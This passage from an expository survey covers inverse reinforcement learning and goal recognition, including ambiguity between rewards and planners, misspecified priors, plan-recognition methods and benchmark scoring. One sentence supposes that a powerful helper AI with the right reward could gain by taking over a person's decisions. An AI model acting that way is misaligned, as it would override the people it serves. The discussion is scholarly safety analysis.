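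The number of extra bits depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore applies only to "c-reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above add at most c bits. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum, and the true pair and its negative are within c bits of each other.

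Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c must be. A NeurIPS reviewer reasonably asked for an upper limit on a similar constant in the submitted draft. If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, 10 bits make it about a thousand times less probable and 30 bits about a billion times. For the negated pair, though, even a real difference in length would mean little, because which sign has the shorter description depends on whether the language's built-in search finds the largest or the smallest item in a list.

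### Whether the true explanation is more complicated

None of this proves that the true pair is complicated. If it were the shortest, Occam's razor would still select it, though narrowly. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a "reasonable" pair, one that fits human judgements about rationality, is not close to the shortest. They argue for this but don't prove it, and say that anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

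Their first argument is that human irrationality is full of detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include this general tendency and also specify how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The conjecture depends on whether the true pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy. Complicated detail is not enough to establish this, because human behaviour is complicated too. If people's behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner in the brain, the shortest program for π might compute both. The indifferent planner would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer than it.

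The second argument deals with this better. A reasonable pair determines how far the agent falls short of its own aims in every state, while the policy alone does not. The degenerate pairs give trivial answers, with no shortfall anywhere for the first two and a loss of 1 at every step for the third. Reasonable answers also seem to depend on who gives them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. To pick one decomposition, the observer must add information about whose judgement to follow.

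That would still add little complexity if a short program could compute the shortfalls from the policy. The third argument is that nobody has found such a program, although philosophers and economists have worked on rationality for a very long time. Economists' theory of revealed preference has a simple rule, that people want what they choose, but it can't distinguish failing at something from wanting to fail. The long, unsuccessful search is some evidence that no short program exists, but not strong evidence, because people have also failed for centuries to find things that turned out to be simple.

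A physicist could explain every event in history with an empty initial state and a single law that lists all the events. As with the indifferent planner, and for the same reason, that explanation is hardly longer than the best one. Yet physicists rely on simplicity to find the right laws. If the argument about preferences works, why doesn't it also undermine physics?

Part of the answer is that physicists mostly want predictions, so any explanation that generates the right events is good enough. When two proposed laws predict different events, an experiment can decide between them. Someone observing a person already knows what that person would do in every experiment, and still has to divide the policy into aims and errors. But a physicist who knew all of history and asked what would have happened otherwise would also need the right division between laws and initial conditions, and simplicity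 may be too weak for that as well. The comparison weakens the conjecture more than the conclusion, because even if the true pair is the shortest, the negated pair is at most c bits longer.

### Assumptions that people share

People constantly infer one another's aims, and they often agree. The theorems apply to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is the assumption that someone who walks to a shop probably wants something from it. Shared assumptions explain why people agree but don't show that they are right, since observers who share a mistaken assumption will agree just as readily.

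Asking the agent doesn't avoid the problem. Speech is behaviour, so a complete policy already includes the walker's answer to any question. "I should have taken the bus" may be an honest regret, a polite remark or a mistake, and the observer can't tell which without a model of how the walker's wishes lead to words. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

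Looking inside the agent might reveal more than its behaviour does. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might find that it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half, or that it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below. But that person would have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

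Another proposal is to derive the planner from the limits on human thought. On resource-rational accounts, many biases are sensible ways to save time and effort, so a theory of how much time and effort thinking takes might predict which mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that such a theory could in principle supply a prior over planners, but consider it extremely difficult in practice. It would also require assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they regard as certainly false. The proposal therefore still needs normative assumptions, though these concern the effort of thinking and the thinker's purpose rather than the mistakes people make.

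Christiano had already reached a similar conclusion, without the theorems, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Such an observer can predict a person perfectly, including their mistakes. But to help that person do better, the observer must know which decisions were mistakes, and a perfect prediction does not show how to separate the good part of a decision from the bad. Christiano therefore recommended that researchers who hope to control AI systems through goal inference pay particular attention to modelling mistakes and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one they learn from.

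Christiano explains why the ambiguity matters to anyone who wants more than an imitation, and the theorems show that neither more data nor a general preference for simplicity will resolve it.

How behaviour is divided into reward and planner can matter in practice, as in the case of advertising. Suppose a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then observes that they buy the product. The purchases fit the explanation that the buyers are rational and want the product, but they also fit the explanation that the buyers want what they always wanted and the advertisement made them act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a powerful helper can be unsafe even if it has the right reward function. If a person falls short of the best policy for their own reward function, a helper that maximises that function gains by taking over the person's decisions.

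### How wrong the assumed planner can be

Most researchers assume a planner that is roughly right and hope to infer a reward function that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate work out when that hope is justified. An agent with reward function R and planner g follows the policy g(R). The observer sees this policy, assumes the planner is f, and infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) is the same policy. The error in the assumed planner is tolerable if R′ is always close enough to R. "Close enough" can mean that both reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

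| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the full ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided the agent sometimes takes every action and its most frequent actions are exactly the best ones | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

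An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can thus be quite wrong about how often the agent makes mistakes, and of what kind, and still infer which action the agent prefers, provided the best action is the most frequent. This condition suits the study of competent people doing familiar things, but not the study of habits that people want to break. If a smoker wants to quit but accepts most of the cigarettes on offer, the observer will wrongly infer that the smoker prefers to smoke.

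The walker who likes to set off north through the park also fails it, but less seriously. If north and east are equally good ways to the shop and the walker goes north nine times in ten, the observer infers that north is better. A robot that acts on this inference will still reach the shop by a shortest route.

The Boltzmann-rational planner depends on the normative assumption that people usually do what is best for them. An observer can't check this assumption from behaviour alone, because that would require knowing which actions are best.

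The planner also includes a discount factor, and here the results are much worse. Take the chain of three states again, with its original rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who believes that the discount factor is 0.89 could settle on these rewards instead:

| Step | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in s0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from s0 to s1 | 0 | −445 |
| Wait in s1 | 0 | 55 |
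| Move from s1 to s2 | 1 | 501 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, waiting in s1 forever is worth 55/0.11 = 500, so the agent should move on and collect 501, which matches what the observer saw. With the true factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 55/0.1 = 550, so a robot that adopts the inferred rewards will go to s1 and stay there.

These rewards and the true ones both fit the behaviour, so the observer could choose either. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises for any two different discount factors, however close, in every environment where actions affect what happens next. On their scale from 0 to 1, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 with any standard planner, and two reward functions that far apart are nearly unrelated. The proof requires only that potential shaping leaves the assumed planner's behaviour unchanged, which is likely to be true of new planners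 too. The standard planners also all discount exponentially, whereas a large body of research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over longer ones. An observer of people may therefore assume the wrong form of discounting as well as the wrong discount factor.

A mistaken belief about the transition probabilities has the same effect, because large rewards and penalties that cancel under the believed probabilities may not cancel under the true ones. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance can be 0.5 or more, however small the error is.

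Their third negative result, which concerns small errors in the observed policy itself, is less serious. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 prefers one room by 0.001. It chooses that room with probability 0.50025, while an agent with the opposite preference chooses it with probability 0.49975. The two preferences are as far apart as they can be, but an observer would need about four million choices to reduce the sampling error to 0.00025, the amount by which each probability differs from 0.5. The proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent, which an observer can rule out by assuming that the agent cares about something to at least some minimum degree.

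Skalse and Abate show that every reward function has a partner that fits the same behaviour but leads to very different behaviour once the discount factor or the transition probabilities change. Assumptions about the agent's true reward therefore do not solve the problem on their own, and the observer also has to restrict the reward functions it is willing to infer. All results that guarantee a correct inference still hold under such a restriction, but the negative results may not.

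Whether restricting the allowed rewards helps depends on the restriction. Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 does not help in the chain example, because dividing all the inferred rewards by 501 brings them within the range and leaves the robot stuck in s1. Allowing a reward only for entering s2 excludes the inferred rewards, but it also excludes an agent that really does like waiting in s1.

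## What choosing from a list can and cannot settle

A closed list of candidate goals restricts the possible reward functions much more than limiting rewards to between −1 and 1. A handful of reward functions is easier to tell apart than infinitely many if the observer also knows the planner and the right goal is on the list. Recognisers built on planning programs are practical examples of how these conditions apply.

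### Keeping the goals that an optimal plan explains

Many earlier plan recognisers compared behaviour with a library of plans written in advance. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planning program that generates plans from a model of the environment. Its rule keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains all the observed actions in the order they occurred, with gaps allowed. In the paper's example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. The rule keeps I and K because each has an optimal plan containing both moves, and it rejects C because no optimal plan to C contains both.

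Going through every optimal plan would take far too long, so Ramírez and Geffner compare two costs instead:

1. the cost of the cheapest plan for the goal;
2. the cost of the cheapest plan for the goal that also contains the observations.

If the costs are equal, the goal stays on the list. An ordinary planning program can compute the second cost after a small change to the problem. Each observed action leaves a marker, which the agent can collect only after the previous one, and the goal also requires collecting them all. For the walker who has just stepped north from (0,0), the cost of reaching the shop is 4 with or without that step. The cost of reaching the office is 4 without it and 6 with it, so the office is removed from the list.

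The same test works when the goal isn't a place. In another of their examples, an agent takes apart a tower of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and then pick T up from the table. Only "tray" explains the last move, because T goes on top of the new tower in that word. In "yeast", T is the bottom block and can stay on the table, and "year" has no T.

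The rule only sorts goals into possible and impossible. It doesn't rank the possible ones, which Ramírez and Geffner themselves called a critical aspect of the model. It also requires the agent to be perfectly rational.

### Scoring goals by what the observations cost

In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner described an example called the Noisy Walk, in which the 2009 rule fails. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid, and the list has six destinations, A to F. A step along a row or column costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The agent ends up at E, but it wanders on the way, and no optimal plan for any of the six destinations contains its moves. The rule therefore rejects all six, including E.

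The 2010 method gives each goal a score instead:

Δ(G) = (cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observations) − (cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not)

It then assumes that agents choose cheaper plans more often, in the exponential form of Boltzmann-rational choice. If O stands for the observations, this gives

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ(G))

and Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into probabilities for the goals.

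After the sixth step of the Noisy Walk, the shortest route to A that contains the agent's moves has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The shortest one that doesn't has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07, so Δ is 3.17. For C, Δ is only 0.83. With β = 1, the observed moves have a probability of 0.04 if the goal is A and 0.30 if it is C, which makes C about seven and a half times as probable as A if the priors are equal. The most probable goals are A, B and C up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone only after step 11. The method therefore ranks wrong goals above the right one for much of the walk, but this is not a fault in the method, since the agent really was walking as if to those places.

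The comparison is with plans that avoid the observations because this can separate goals that an earlier measure scores equally. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner had suggested measuring the extra cost over the best plan of all. Suppose the walker's list also includes a park at (0,2), straight north of the start, and the walker steps north. The step fits an optimal plan for each goal, so the extra cost is 0 for both the park and the shop. A walker to the shop could start east instead without taking more steps, so Δ is 0 for the shop. A walker to the park who avoids the step north needs four steps instead of two, so Δ is −2 for the park. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.5 for the shop and 0.88 for the park, so the step is stronger evidence for the park.

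The method compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed steps with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. This shortcut matters on small grids. Only one of the six shortest routes to the shop begins with two steps north, so if all six are equally likely, those steps have a probability of 1/6. The formula gives 1/2 because there is a route of the same length without them. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and defend the shortcut for cases where low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans of the two kinds are unique or differ in cost.

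### What the observer fixes in advance

These methods rank goals only after the observer has settled a good deal else:

- the environment, including the agent's starting point and the effect of every action;
- the cost of each action to the agent, so that a walker who enjoys the park needs different numbers from one who doesn't;
- a planner that is optimal in the 2009 version and nearly optimal, with some value of β, in the 2010 version;
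- a list that contains the true goal, and in the 2010 version a prior probability for each goal.

Relaxing one of these assumptions usually means specifying something else. Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* extends the approach to agents who cannot see the whole situation. In one example, a man wants item A, item B or both, and searches three drawers. He opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The method raises the probability that he wants only A from 0.4 to 0.53, and lowers the probability of only B from 0.4 to 0.31 and of both from 0.2 to 0.16. To calculate this, the observer must know that the man gives A a 60% chance of being in drawer 1 and B a 10% chance, and that he overlooks an item in an open drawer one time in five. The agent and the observer share the entire model except the goal.

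Someone also has to write the list, and completing it can be harder than it looks. In one of the 2010 test problems, a hacker may want to break into a server, vandalise it or steal from it. Since a hacker may want several of these at once, Ramírez and Geffner added to the list combinations of up to three attacks on three different servers.

In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their definition of the task assumes the list contains the true goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the planning program with a language model but makes the same assumption.

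The rest of this section covers how much the list itself contributes, based on published theorems and inferences from them. The walker's numbers are illustrations calculated from the formulas.

### When the planner is known and the true goal is listed

Suppose the observer watches several independent trips by a walker who has the same goal each time. Each trip changes the logarithm of the odds between the shop and the office by

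log P(trip | shop) − log P(trip | office)

If the walker really is going to the shop, the average change per trip is

D(shop ‖ office) = Σ P(x | shop) log [P(x | shop) / P(x | office)]

where the sum runs over everything the observer might see on a trip. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second set of predictions fits data that follow the first. It is zero when the two goals predict exactly the same behaviour and positive otherwise. If it is positive, the odds of the true goal grow exponentially with the number of trips, and sooner or later they outweigh any prior that gave the true goal some chance.

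For the Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1, the divergence is 0.76 (using natural logarithms) if the observer notes only the first step of each trip. After five trips, the odds of the shop over the office have typically grown by a factor of exp(3.8), or about 45. An observer who initially thought the office four times as likely as the shop would now favour the shop by about 11 to 1.

When the divergence is zero, the odds between the two goals depend only on the prior. If a chemist's shares its entrance with the shop, each walk is equally probable for either errand, so even a thousand trips would not change the odds. Seeing what the walker carries home might distinguish the two errands, because the divergence depends on what the observer records as well as on what the walker does.

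With enough data, choosing from a list will therefore identify the true goal if the list includes it, the listed goals predict different behaviour, and the assumed planner is correct. The proofs about reward ambiguity don't contradict this, because they concern reward functions that the list leaves out.

### Rewards that never appear on the list

In the earlier chain of three states, a recogniser whose list contains "reach s2" gives that goal the original rewards and never evaluates the shaped ones, although the agent's behaviour is also consistent with them.

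The short list gave the shaped rewards a prior of 0 by leaving them out. Suppose the observer instead adds them as a second candidate with a prior of 0.3. Potential shaping changes the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with the same probability under either candidate. The divergence between the two candidates is therefore zero, and the posterior for the shaped rewards stays at 0.3 after any number of observations.

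That doesn't matter if we only want to know where the agent will stop in this chain. But if the discount factor drops to 0.5 and the agent has the shaped rewards, it will stay in s1, and "reach s2" will be the wrong prediction. Choosing from the list answers a narrower question than which rewards the agent has.

Giving a reward a prior of 0 can be sensible. Few people would insist that someone walking to the shop might value each doorstep along the way. But the reason for leaving out such rewards comes from knowledge of people, which the observer would also need to choose a prior for IRL.

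### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem also applies to a list of candidate goals, however short. Every goal on the list has a planner that fits the behaviour perfectly.

The effect appears with just two goals and two planners. Suppose the list contains the shop and the office, with equal priors. A competent walker takes a shortest route to the goal. A confused walker does the same but mixes up north and south, and so arrives at the shop when looking for the office. The observer thinks a walker is competent with probability 0.95, whatever the goal. The observer then sees a walker go to the shop.

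| Goal | Planner | Prior | Posterior after a walk to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Competent | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Shop | Confused | 0.025 | 0 |
| Office | Competent | 0.475 | 0 |
| Office | Confused | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The observer ends up 95% sure that the walker's goal is the shop, which is how sure the observer was that the walker was competent. If the walker has the same goal and the same planner every day, the probability stays at 0.95 even after a thousand more walks. An observer who gives each planner a probability of 0.5 learns nothing about the goal from any number of walks.

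Nearly everyone would say there is far less than a 5% chance that a person would go to the wrong place a thousand times without noticing. That judgement is a normative assumption that doesn't come from the list of candidate goals. A longer list wouldn't help, because the number of goal and planner pairs that fit the behaviour grows with the number of goals.

Recognisers therefore get the planner from elsewhere. Ramírez and Geffner assume one, while Elhadad and colleagues use imitation to train a separate policy for each candidate goal. Imitation can capture habits such as walking through the park, but it needs examples whose goals are already known, and it assumes that the next walker will behave like those in the examples.

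### When the true goal is missing

The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1 when none of those goals is right. For example, the list might again contain only the shop and the office while the walker goes to the park, two steps north from (0,0) to (0,2). One of the six shortest routes to the shop begins with these two steps, and no shortest route to the office begins with a step north. If all shortest routes to a goal are equally likely, the shop has probability 1 after the first step and still has probability 1 when the walker reaches the park.

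The certainty about the shop came entirely from leaving the park off the list. If the park had been on it with the same prior, its probability would have been 6/7 by then, because a walker going to the park always goes north twice, while a walker going to the shop does so only one time in six.

A planner that allows for mistakes hardly changes the result. With β = 1, each step north multiplies the odds of the shop against the office by about 7.4, so the probability of the shop is 0.98 when the walker reaches the park. Suppose the walker then sits on a bench there, in open ground, and the model treats each minute of waiting as an action with a reward of −1. Waiting is a mistake for either goal, but only a step east begins a shortest route from the park to the shop, while steps east and south both begin shortest routes to the office. With fewer good moves available, a walker bound for the shop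 is more likely to make any particular mistake. Each minute on the bench therefore multiplies the odds of the shop by about 1.5, and ten minutes raise them from 55 to 1 to about 2,900 to 1.

Once the observer counted the waiting as an action, the 2009 rule would at least have eliminated both the shop and the office, leaving no goals, because no optimal plan for either includes sitting on a bench. An empty result shows that some assumption is wrong, but not necessarily that the true goal is missing from the list. In the Noisy Walk, the true goal was on the list and the agent was merely careless.

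The 2010 method always returns an answer, even when every goal on the list explains the behaviour badly. Suppose the walker passes the park and continues to (0,3). The score Δ is now 2 for the shop and 6 for the office, so with β = 1 the walk has a likelihood of 0.12 for the shop and 0.002 for the office. Both likelihoods are low, but dividing by their total still gives the shop a probability of 0.98. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe a related way of reading the scores, which keeps the goals with the smallest extra cost. This rule also always keeps at least one achievable goal, however large its extra cost.

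### Where belief goes in the long run

More data would eventually correct these mistakes if the true goal were on the list, but if it is missing, more data make the observer surer of a wrong goal. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even when the model is wrong. These are the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Berk had noticed this connection, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017).

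*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the result for a finite list. After t independent observations, the odds between candidates A and B have grown by a factor of roughly

exp(t × [D(truth ‖ B) − D(truth ‖ A)])

If A is the true goal, D(truth ‖ A) is zero and the odds grow as described earlier. If neither candidate is true, the odds still grow exponentially in favour of whichever has the smaller divergence from the truth.

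The difference needn't be large. In the textbook's example, a signal actually appears two times in three. Candidate A predicts that it will appear four times in five, and B predicts half the time. The divergences, in natural logarithms, are 0.049 for A and 0.057 for B, so A describes the signal only slightly better. After a thousand observations, the odds are still around 2,700 to 1 in A's favour.

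With candidates that differ more, the observer needs only a few trips. Suppose the observer records whether the walker's first turn is north. Under goal A this happens with probability 0.5 and under goal B with probability 0.05. In truth the walker has some third goal and turns north with probability 0.8. The expected change in the log-odds of A over B on each trip is

0.8 log(0.5/0.05) + 0.2 log(0.5/0.95) = 1.71

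The evidence against A itself builds up far more slowly. Compared with a correct description of the walker, A loses on each trip

0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

| Trips | Typical odds of A over B | Typical odds of the correct description over A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 5,300 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 16 | 800 billion to 1 | 22 to 1 |

The recogniser reports only the middle column. To compute the last one, an observer would already need the correct description.

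The observer can still notice that something is wrong by checking A's predictions directly. If A is true, about half the first turns should be north. Four out of five would not be suspicious, since A would produce at least that many nearly one time in five. Sixteen out of twenty would be suspicious, since A would produce at least that many only about 6 times in 1,000. But goal recognition often has to rely on part of a single journey, which provides little data for this check.

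The check also can't show which assumption has failed, because the same twenty trips fit two explanations. A walker who turns north eight times in ten may have a goal that isn't on the list. Or A may be the right goal and the walker may simply like the northern route, in which case the observer who settled on A was right about the goal but wrong about the planner.

A posterior can become more certain while the data become less plausible under every candidate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* considers a signal that has probability q under A and 1 − q under B, and that appears every time. If q is 0.7, twenty appearances in a row put the odds at about 23 million to 1 for A, although the probability of such a run under A is only 0.0008. The observer also still expects three in ten future signals to be of the other kind.

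### Ties and doubts about the model

Berk's theorem does not cover what happens when two wrong candidates are equally close to the truth. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges, and a simpler case shows the reason. Suppose a walker turns north on half of all trips, while one candidate goal predicts 60% and the other 40%. Each trip is equally likely to multiply the odds by 1.5 in favour of either goal, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After a hundred trips, more than a third of observers would hold odds of at least 57 to 1 for one of the goals, and they would be evenly divided over which.

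The true goal can be missing even from an infinite set of candidates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, under conditions on the model and the prior, belief then gathers near the closest available hypotheses, even in very large models. IRL uses a continuum of reward functions, which makes the true one less likely to be missing but also produces many exact ties in how well the functions fit the behaviour.

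Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that Bayesian updating can favour some explanations over others even when they fit the data equally well. The example is a worker with an unsuccessful career. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she may have some ability that unfavourable circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit her record equally well, but the second needs two exact coincidences and the first needs only one. If she starts from any smooth prior that gives some weight to every combination of ability and circumstances, she comes to believe that she has no ability. This preference comes from the shape of the model rather than from her record, and she may well be wrong.

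Admitting some doubt about the planner can prevent false certainty. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* presents an example from Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2015) that also applies to the walker. Suppose an observer thinks that a walker to the shop turns north on about 70% of trips and a walker to the office on about 30%, but gives every other rate a small probability. If the long-run rate is near 70% or 30%, the observer becomes nearly certain of the goal. At any other rate, the trips favour neither goal, and the observer returns to the prior.

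This observer would not become overconfident after watching a walker who turns north eight times in ten. But a second observer, who expected 80% and had the same small doubt, would become nearly certain of the shop after watching the same walker. The two might never agree, however long they watched.

Another precaution is to put "something else" on the list. This candidate also needs a likelihood, and the result depends on which one is chosen. If "something else" means that each of the four directions is equally likely at every step, the walker's two steps north have a likelihood of 1/16 under "something else" and 1/6 under the shop. With equal priors for the three candidates, the shop still has a probability of 0.73, against 0.27 for "something else", although the walker is already in the park. Elhadad and colleagues leave goals outside the list to future work and say that recognising them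 will need further tools, such as novelty detection.

### How long two goals can look alike

If the list and the planner are right, the remaining practical question is how soon the agent's behaviour will reveal its goal. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) answer this before the agent moves, using a measure called worst-case distinctiveness. It is the length of the longest non-distinctive path, the opening stretch that optimal plans for two listed goals can share. For the shop and the office it is 2, because optimal plans for both can start with the two steps east to (2,0).

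To calculate it, Keren and colleagues imagine two agents with different goals who start together, and they count each step the agents take together as slightly shorter than a step taken alone. The difference is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so each agent still follows a shortest route, but they stay together as long as they can. An ordinary planning program can find the point where they separate. For a longer list of goals, the researchers repeat the calculation for each pair and take the largest result.

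A designer can change the environment to make the number smaller. Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall where passengers for domestic and international flights may walk the same four steps before they have to turn left or right. One well-placed barrier reduces the number to 0 without lengthening anyone's shortest route. A fence on the east side of (0,0) would do the same for the walker. Three shortest routes to the shop and three to the office would remain, all still four steps long, but the routes to the shop would start with a different step from the routes to the office.

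Worst-case distinctiveness is the longest that an optimal agent's goal can remain ambiguous. An agent that wastes steps can remain ambiguous for longer. If the walker may waste up to two steps, the walks to the shop and the office can coincide for four steps before the fence goes up: one east, one back, and two east again. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to agents who don't act optimally, and *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* extends it to observers who miss some of the agent's actions.

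The guarantee also covers only the goals on the list. Keren and colleagues prove that once an observer has seen more steps than the worst-case distinctiveness, at most one listed goal still has an optimal plan that fits. There may be no such goal, and if one remains, it may be wrong. With the fence in place and only the shop and the office on the list, an observer who sees a single step north would conclude that the walker is going to the shop. But a walker going to the park would take the same first two steps. Adding the park to the list would raise the worst-case distinctiveness from 0 back to 2, so the observer would know to wait.

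## Benchmark tests in which the true goal is on the list

Researchers can mark a recogniser right or wrong only if they know the agent's goal. In most benchmark tests, they therefore write a list of goals, pick one and generate behaviour that achieves it. They then give the recogniser the list and part of the behaviour. The true goal is always on the list, and the researchers also decide how the agent behaves. Under these conditions, the tests measure how much behaviour a recogniser needs to tell the goals apart, and how much knowing the agent's habits helps.

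### How many goals remain

Later tests followed the design that Ramírez and Geffner used in 2009. For each hidden goal, they computed an optimal plan. The observations were either the whole plan or a random 10, 30, 50 or 70% of its actions, with three samples drawn at each percentage. They used four kinds of problem. In Block-Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 English words, which together use only eight letters. In Logistics, the observer must work out where packages are going. In the two grid problems, the agent travels to one of several places, and in IPC-Grid+ it needs keys to get there.

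Their rule keeps every goal that has an optimal plan consistent with the observed actions. In this test, the observed actions come from an optimal plan for the hidden goal, so the rule always keeps that goal. The test therefore measures only how many other goals the rule keeps.

| Problem | Goals on the list | Left after 10% of the plan | Left after 30% | Left after 50% | Left after the whole plan |
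|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-Words | 20.3 | 10.3 | 3.71 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| Grid-Navigation | 11.3 | 2.03 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Logistics | 10.0 | 2.45 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| IPC-Grid+ | 6.5 | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

These are averages over hundreds of problems. A Block-Words plan has only about nine actions, so 10% of it is usually one action, which rules out half the words. In Logistics, 10% is about two actions, which rule out three quarters of the destinations. Ramírez and Geffner explain that Block-Words is harder because words that share letters also share actions. If many words contain an E, for example, the observer learns little from seeing the agent move the E.

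Benchmark scores therefore depend on the list of candidate goals as well as on the method. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) gives an example in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The agent's first four actions free the D and the E and put the E on top of the D, which fits both RED and BED. If BED were not on the list, the same actions would leave only RED, and the recogniser would appear to need less evidence.

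Some candidate goals remain tied even after the whole plan has been observed. One likely reason is that one word can be the lower part of another. An agent that has built RAW has also built most of DRAW, and under the 2009 rule, stopping doesn't count as evidence.

Ties were more common in the Kitchen problem that Ramírez and Geffner added in 2010. The agent is making breakfast, lunch or dinner, and the observer sees only which objects it takes and which appliances it uses. After 10% of the plan, an average of 1.25 of the three meals tied as most probable. After the full plan, the average was 1.47, as it would be if about half of the problems ended in a two-way tie. By then the true meal was always among the most probable, but the observer often could not tell it from another meal. More observations of the same kind will not separate two meals that require the same visible actions.

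### What counts as a right answer

In the 2010 tests, an answer counts as right if the hidden goal is among those tied for first place, so a recogniser that always returned the whole list would get a perfect score. Ramírez and Geffner therefore also report the number of tied goals.

Even on this generous measure, a correct method can miss the hidden goal. In a small grid problem, the 2010 method left the hidden goal out of the leading group a quarter of the time after 10% of the plan, although the agent followed an optimal plan and the program computed every cost exactly. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable, because observed actions that fit the hidden goal can be stronger evidence for another goal, as the walker's step north was for the park.

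Later researchers often use "accuracy" in a different sense. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, a recogniser classifies every goal on the list as true or false, and accuracy is the share of these classifications that are right. With four candidates, a recogniser that returns one wrong goal still classifies the two other wrong goals correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. With 20 candidates, its accuracy would be 90%. Precision (the share of returned goals that are true) and recall (the share of true goals that the recogniser returns) are more informative.

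The recogniser in that study uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to learn how to reach each listed goal, and then compares the observed behaviour with what it has learned. The researchers tested it on blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid, with four deliberately similar goals in each problem. In the blocks problems, with 10% of the plan visible, its accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on how it made the comparison, while Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method scored 0.44. The older method returned the true goal 90% of the time (a recall of 0.90), but it also returned several wrong goals, so its precision was only 0.25. The new recogniser's precision was about 0.8.

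Part of this advantage arose because the new recogniser received the state of the environment at each observed step as well as the action, while the older method uses only actions. When the researchers withheld the states, the new recogniser still did well on blocks and Hanoi, but its average accuracy on the grid was only 0.54. On a grid, a step east is a good move from about half of all squares, so an observer who doesn't know where the agent is can infer little from it.

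The recogniser did not need well-trained policies. After 500 practice runs, some policies still strayed from their goals, yet training for up to 30,000 runs made little difference to the results. Rough differences in behaviour are enough to pick one goal out of four. The study even calls the rewards behind an agent's choices "redundant" for goal recognition. That is fair if the observer only wants to identify the goal, but it also means that a good score is no evidence that the recogniser has found the agent's reward function.

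### Learning habits from labelled journeys

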